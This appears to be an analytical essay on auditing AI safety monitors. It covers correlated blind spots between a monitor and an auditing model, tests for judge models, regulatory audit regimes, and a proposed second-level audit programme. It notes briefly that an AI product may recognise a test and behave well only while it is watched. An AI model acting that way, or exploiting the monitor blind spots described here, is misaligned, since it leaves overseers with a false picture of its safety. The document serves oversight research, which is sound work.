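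Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to do for AI than for factory emissions. Two engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney, but lawyers can disagree widely about whether an AI system complies with the AI Act. If an auditor's pay depends on matching a second team's labels, the auditor gains by learning that team's habits, including its mistakes. A fairer bonus would be based only on planted violations and cases on which several specialists had independently agreed.

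The market for auditing AI developers is also smaller than Gujarat's, which had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment. Few organisations can audit a leading AI developer, and some of them also hope to sell it other services. An auditor needs months to learn how such a company works, so appointing a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books.

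The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was known to punish them. An honest audit of an AI monitor would change much less if nobody acted on it. Pollution auditors and re-checkers both measure a plant's emissions, but an AI product may recognise a test and behave well for its auditor and re-checker alike.

### When the auditor is a model

An auditing model can reread far more sessions than people can, but it may miss the same violations as the monitor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that two models share. Let p₁ be the share of violations that the monitor misses, p₂ the share that the auditing model misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

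share missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose there are 1,000 violations, and the monitor and the auditing model each miss 100 of them. The auditing model reads everything, and specialists throw out its false positives. The audit then calculates the monitor's recall from the 900 violations that the auditing model found:

| Correlation | Monitor's misses that the audit finds | Monitor's misses that stay hidden | Recall the audit reports |
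|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.26 | 67 | 33 | 93% |
| 0.36 | 58 | 42 | 94% |
| 0.60 | 36 | 64 | 96% |

The monitor's true recall is 90% in every row. At a correlation of 0.60, the audit misses most of the monitor's errors and makes the monitor look better than it is, which no one could tell from the audit's figures alone.

These correlations are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.60, the highest of any pair. The average was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

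effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as many votes. The models are no longer the newest. Some of their "errors" were on sentences that people disagree about, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on sentences that at least 80% of people had labelled the same way.

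Using a better model as the auditor may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. A model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A provider that audits a small, cheap monitor with its own best model should expect the audit to overstate the monitor's accuracy in the same way.

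The usual remedy is an auditing model from another company, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge factual claims, and took the verdicts from both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, against 9.8% for the same family), and with another method it was slightly higher. This share depends on each model's accuracy as well as the correlation, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, found a larger difference in correlation (0.53 within families and 0.34 across them), yet its 21 judges were equivalent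 to only about 2.6 independent votes. A buyer should therefore measure how often a particular pair makes the same errors instead of assuming that models from different companies will make different ones.

Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, one of the decision models that Beno tested on coding agents. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. In some of these cases, the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

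For some kinds of violation, a monitor and its auditor would together miss many cases even if their errors were uncorrelated. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real social media videos whose harm is spread over several parts. On one set, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 33% of the harmful videos and GPT-5.4 12.5%. Even if the two never recognised the same video, together they would find only about 45%, so using one to audit the other would still miss more than half.

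### Tests for an auditing model

The auditing model should first be tested on cases with known answers, including violations that the monitor is known to have missed. In the example, the auditing model finds 90% of all violations but only 36% of the monitor's misses, so a test on ordinary violations would overstate how well it finds misses. Suppose a provider has collected 50 confirmed misses from random samples, planted tests and outside tips. If the auditing model recognises 18 of them, its recall on such cases is probably between 24% and 50%, and the provider should not use the model to estimate the monitor's recall.

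Rewording a policy without changing its meaning shows whether a model's verdicts depend on the meaning or the wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models records of AI agents at work and a safety policy, then changed only the policy. Three people confirmed that the reworded versions meant the same as the original. Moving an exception to the start of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Making a strict policy lenient changed 32% to 71%, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts did depend on what the policy said.

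The one large model in the study, GPT-5.6-sol, did better. Rewording a case changed its verdict no more often than running the same case again did. It still gave different verdicts on some clear cases, but these differences may be random variation, which an auditor can reduce by running each case several times. Weng and colleagues also found that rewording led different models to err on different cases. A second model from another family should therefore catch more of these errors than of the errors that models share.

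To find out whether a model favours a position when choosing between A and B, the tester swaps them and checks that the verdict follows the content. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both orders with three sets of instructions, so each judge sees every item in six versions. The test is easy to run and worthwhile, since all nine of Kohli's judges favoured answer A when comparing two answers, although the prompt warned them against it. But it does little to detect errors that judges share. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels in the main test, the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes.

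Another test needs no reference labels. The tester asks about a claim and its opposite separately, for example whether a session breaks the rule and whether it complies. A model that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test detects 6 shared errors. If both reject the true claim in the other 4, their answers are consistent and the test misses those errors. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models' written answers shared. The test therefore gives only a minimum count of shared errors, and a model trained to be consistent can give no contradictory answers while making many errors.

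None of these tests replaces having people label a random sample without seeing the models' verdicts. People also make some of the same errors as each other, but fewer of those are errors the models make too.

### Four ways to organise outside checks

Large online platforms and listed companies already undergo mandatory audits. The other two arrangements below are proposals for AI:

| | Who pays the auditor | Who gets access | Who checks the checker |
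|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act | The platform | The audit firm, which has a right to data and premises | The European Commission receives the reports, but no body specialises in inspecting the auditors |
| US audits of listed companies | The audited company | The audit firm, and later the inspectors who open its files | An oversight board, under the federal securities regulator |
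| Licensed private regulators | The regulated company | The private regulator it hires | The government that grants the licence |
| Frontier AI auditing | Mostly the developer for now | Auditors, to a depth that depends on the level of assurance | A proposed non-profit "auditor of auditors" |

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of Article 37 audits with the first. Of the 23 services it covers, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Yet auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of the individual obligations, down from 11% the year before, and positive ones on 79%, up from 72%. These results are consistent if failing one obligation is usually enough for a negative overall opinion.

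The overall opinions are hard to compare, however. X's auditors found no failed obligations but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Only some reports listed how the auditor had tested each obligation. The fall in negative opinions could mean that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient. In Gujarat, repeat measurements made it possible to distinguish the two, but Article 37 doesn't require any. ChatGPT is now on the Commission's list of very large services, so it will need these audits too.

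In US financial auditing, inspectors recheck some audits, but companies still pay their own auditors. A 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The board's inspectors choose past audits and examine whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. According to the board's staff, the evidence fell short in 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, compared with 46% in 2023. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors partly choose risky ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, these were professional auditors who knew they might be inspected, and AI auditors whom nobody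 inspects are unlikely to do better.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further and proposes letting private companies do the regulating. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's software may approve fraudulent transactions. It would then license private regulators that could show they achieve that outcome, and require banks to hire one. Competition should lead these regulators to invest in better tools, such as automatic sampling of a bank's transactions, but they could also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this through licensing and rules on integrity. That works only if the government can measure the outcome without relying on the regulator's own figures, so someone still has to draw an independent sample. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield had a position at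 OpenAI and Clark at Anthropic, two companies that such a scheme could cover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for auditing AI. It proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions. Its four levels of assurance differ in how far an audit relies on what the company says. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, as the next goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do audits at level 3 or 4.

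Brundage and colleagues address the question of who audits the auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would resemble the US oversight board. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They are less definite about payment, but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this work should be a high priority, though it can't show that central payment works without the other changes.

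### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Critics can object that a second level of audit costs too much. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated gross costs of about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, benefits of $7,300. For an AI monitor, the main cost is paying skilled people to read sessions. If a first auditor spends 333 hours reading 10,000 sessions, rereading a fifth of them takes another 67 hours. That is a small expense for a large provider, but a small company could find it hard to hire anyone qualified. A regulator could limit second-level audits to large providers and to monitors whose mistakes do serious harm.

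Secrecy is a harder objection, because an audit exposes private conversations and trade secrets, and details of the monitor could help evaders. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then be relying on a model again, so a trusted person would have to compare some of the summaries with the originals.

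Audits can also become a formality. Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, standard forms and, on paper, severe penalties, yet 29% of the pollution readings were false. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them. The remedy was to measure the pollution again. An AI auditor can likewise relabel sessions instead of checking that the provider has a procedure for labelling them. A yearly report can go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers twice within three months of its launch, so an audit from June 2026 would have described a monitor that no longer existed in August.

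### A minimum programme

Suppose the first auditor has relabelled 10,000 of a provider's sessions, partly with a model. A second-level audit should include at least these steps:

1. A regulator, or a fund that all providers pay into, chooses and pays the second team. The team has no other business with the provider or the first auditor.
2. The team itself draws 2,000 of the 10,000 sessions at random, including ones that the first auditor cleared. Two specialists label each session without seeing earlier verdicts. At two minutes per reading, this takes about 133 hours.
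3. Because so few random sessions contain rare violations, the team slips 100 planted violations into the first auditor's workload and counts how many it finds.
4. The team tests any auditing model on at least 50 violations that the monitor is known to have missed, and repeats some cases with reworded policies and swapped labels.
5. The team publishes the sampling method, the versions of the policy and models, and the number of disagreements, but no private conversations.
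6. If the first auditor's error rate exceeds a limit set in advance, it repeats the audit at its own expense. An auditor that keeps failing loses its accreditation.
7. A named public official settles disputes that the two teams cannot resolve and publishes the reasons.
8. The findings expire when the provider makes a major change to the policy, the monitor or the threshold.
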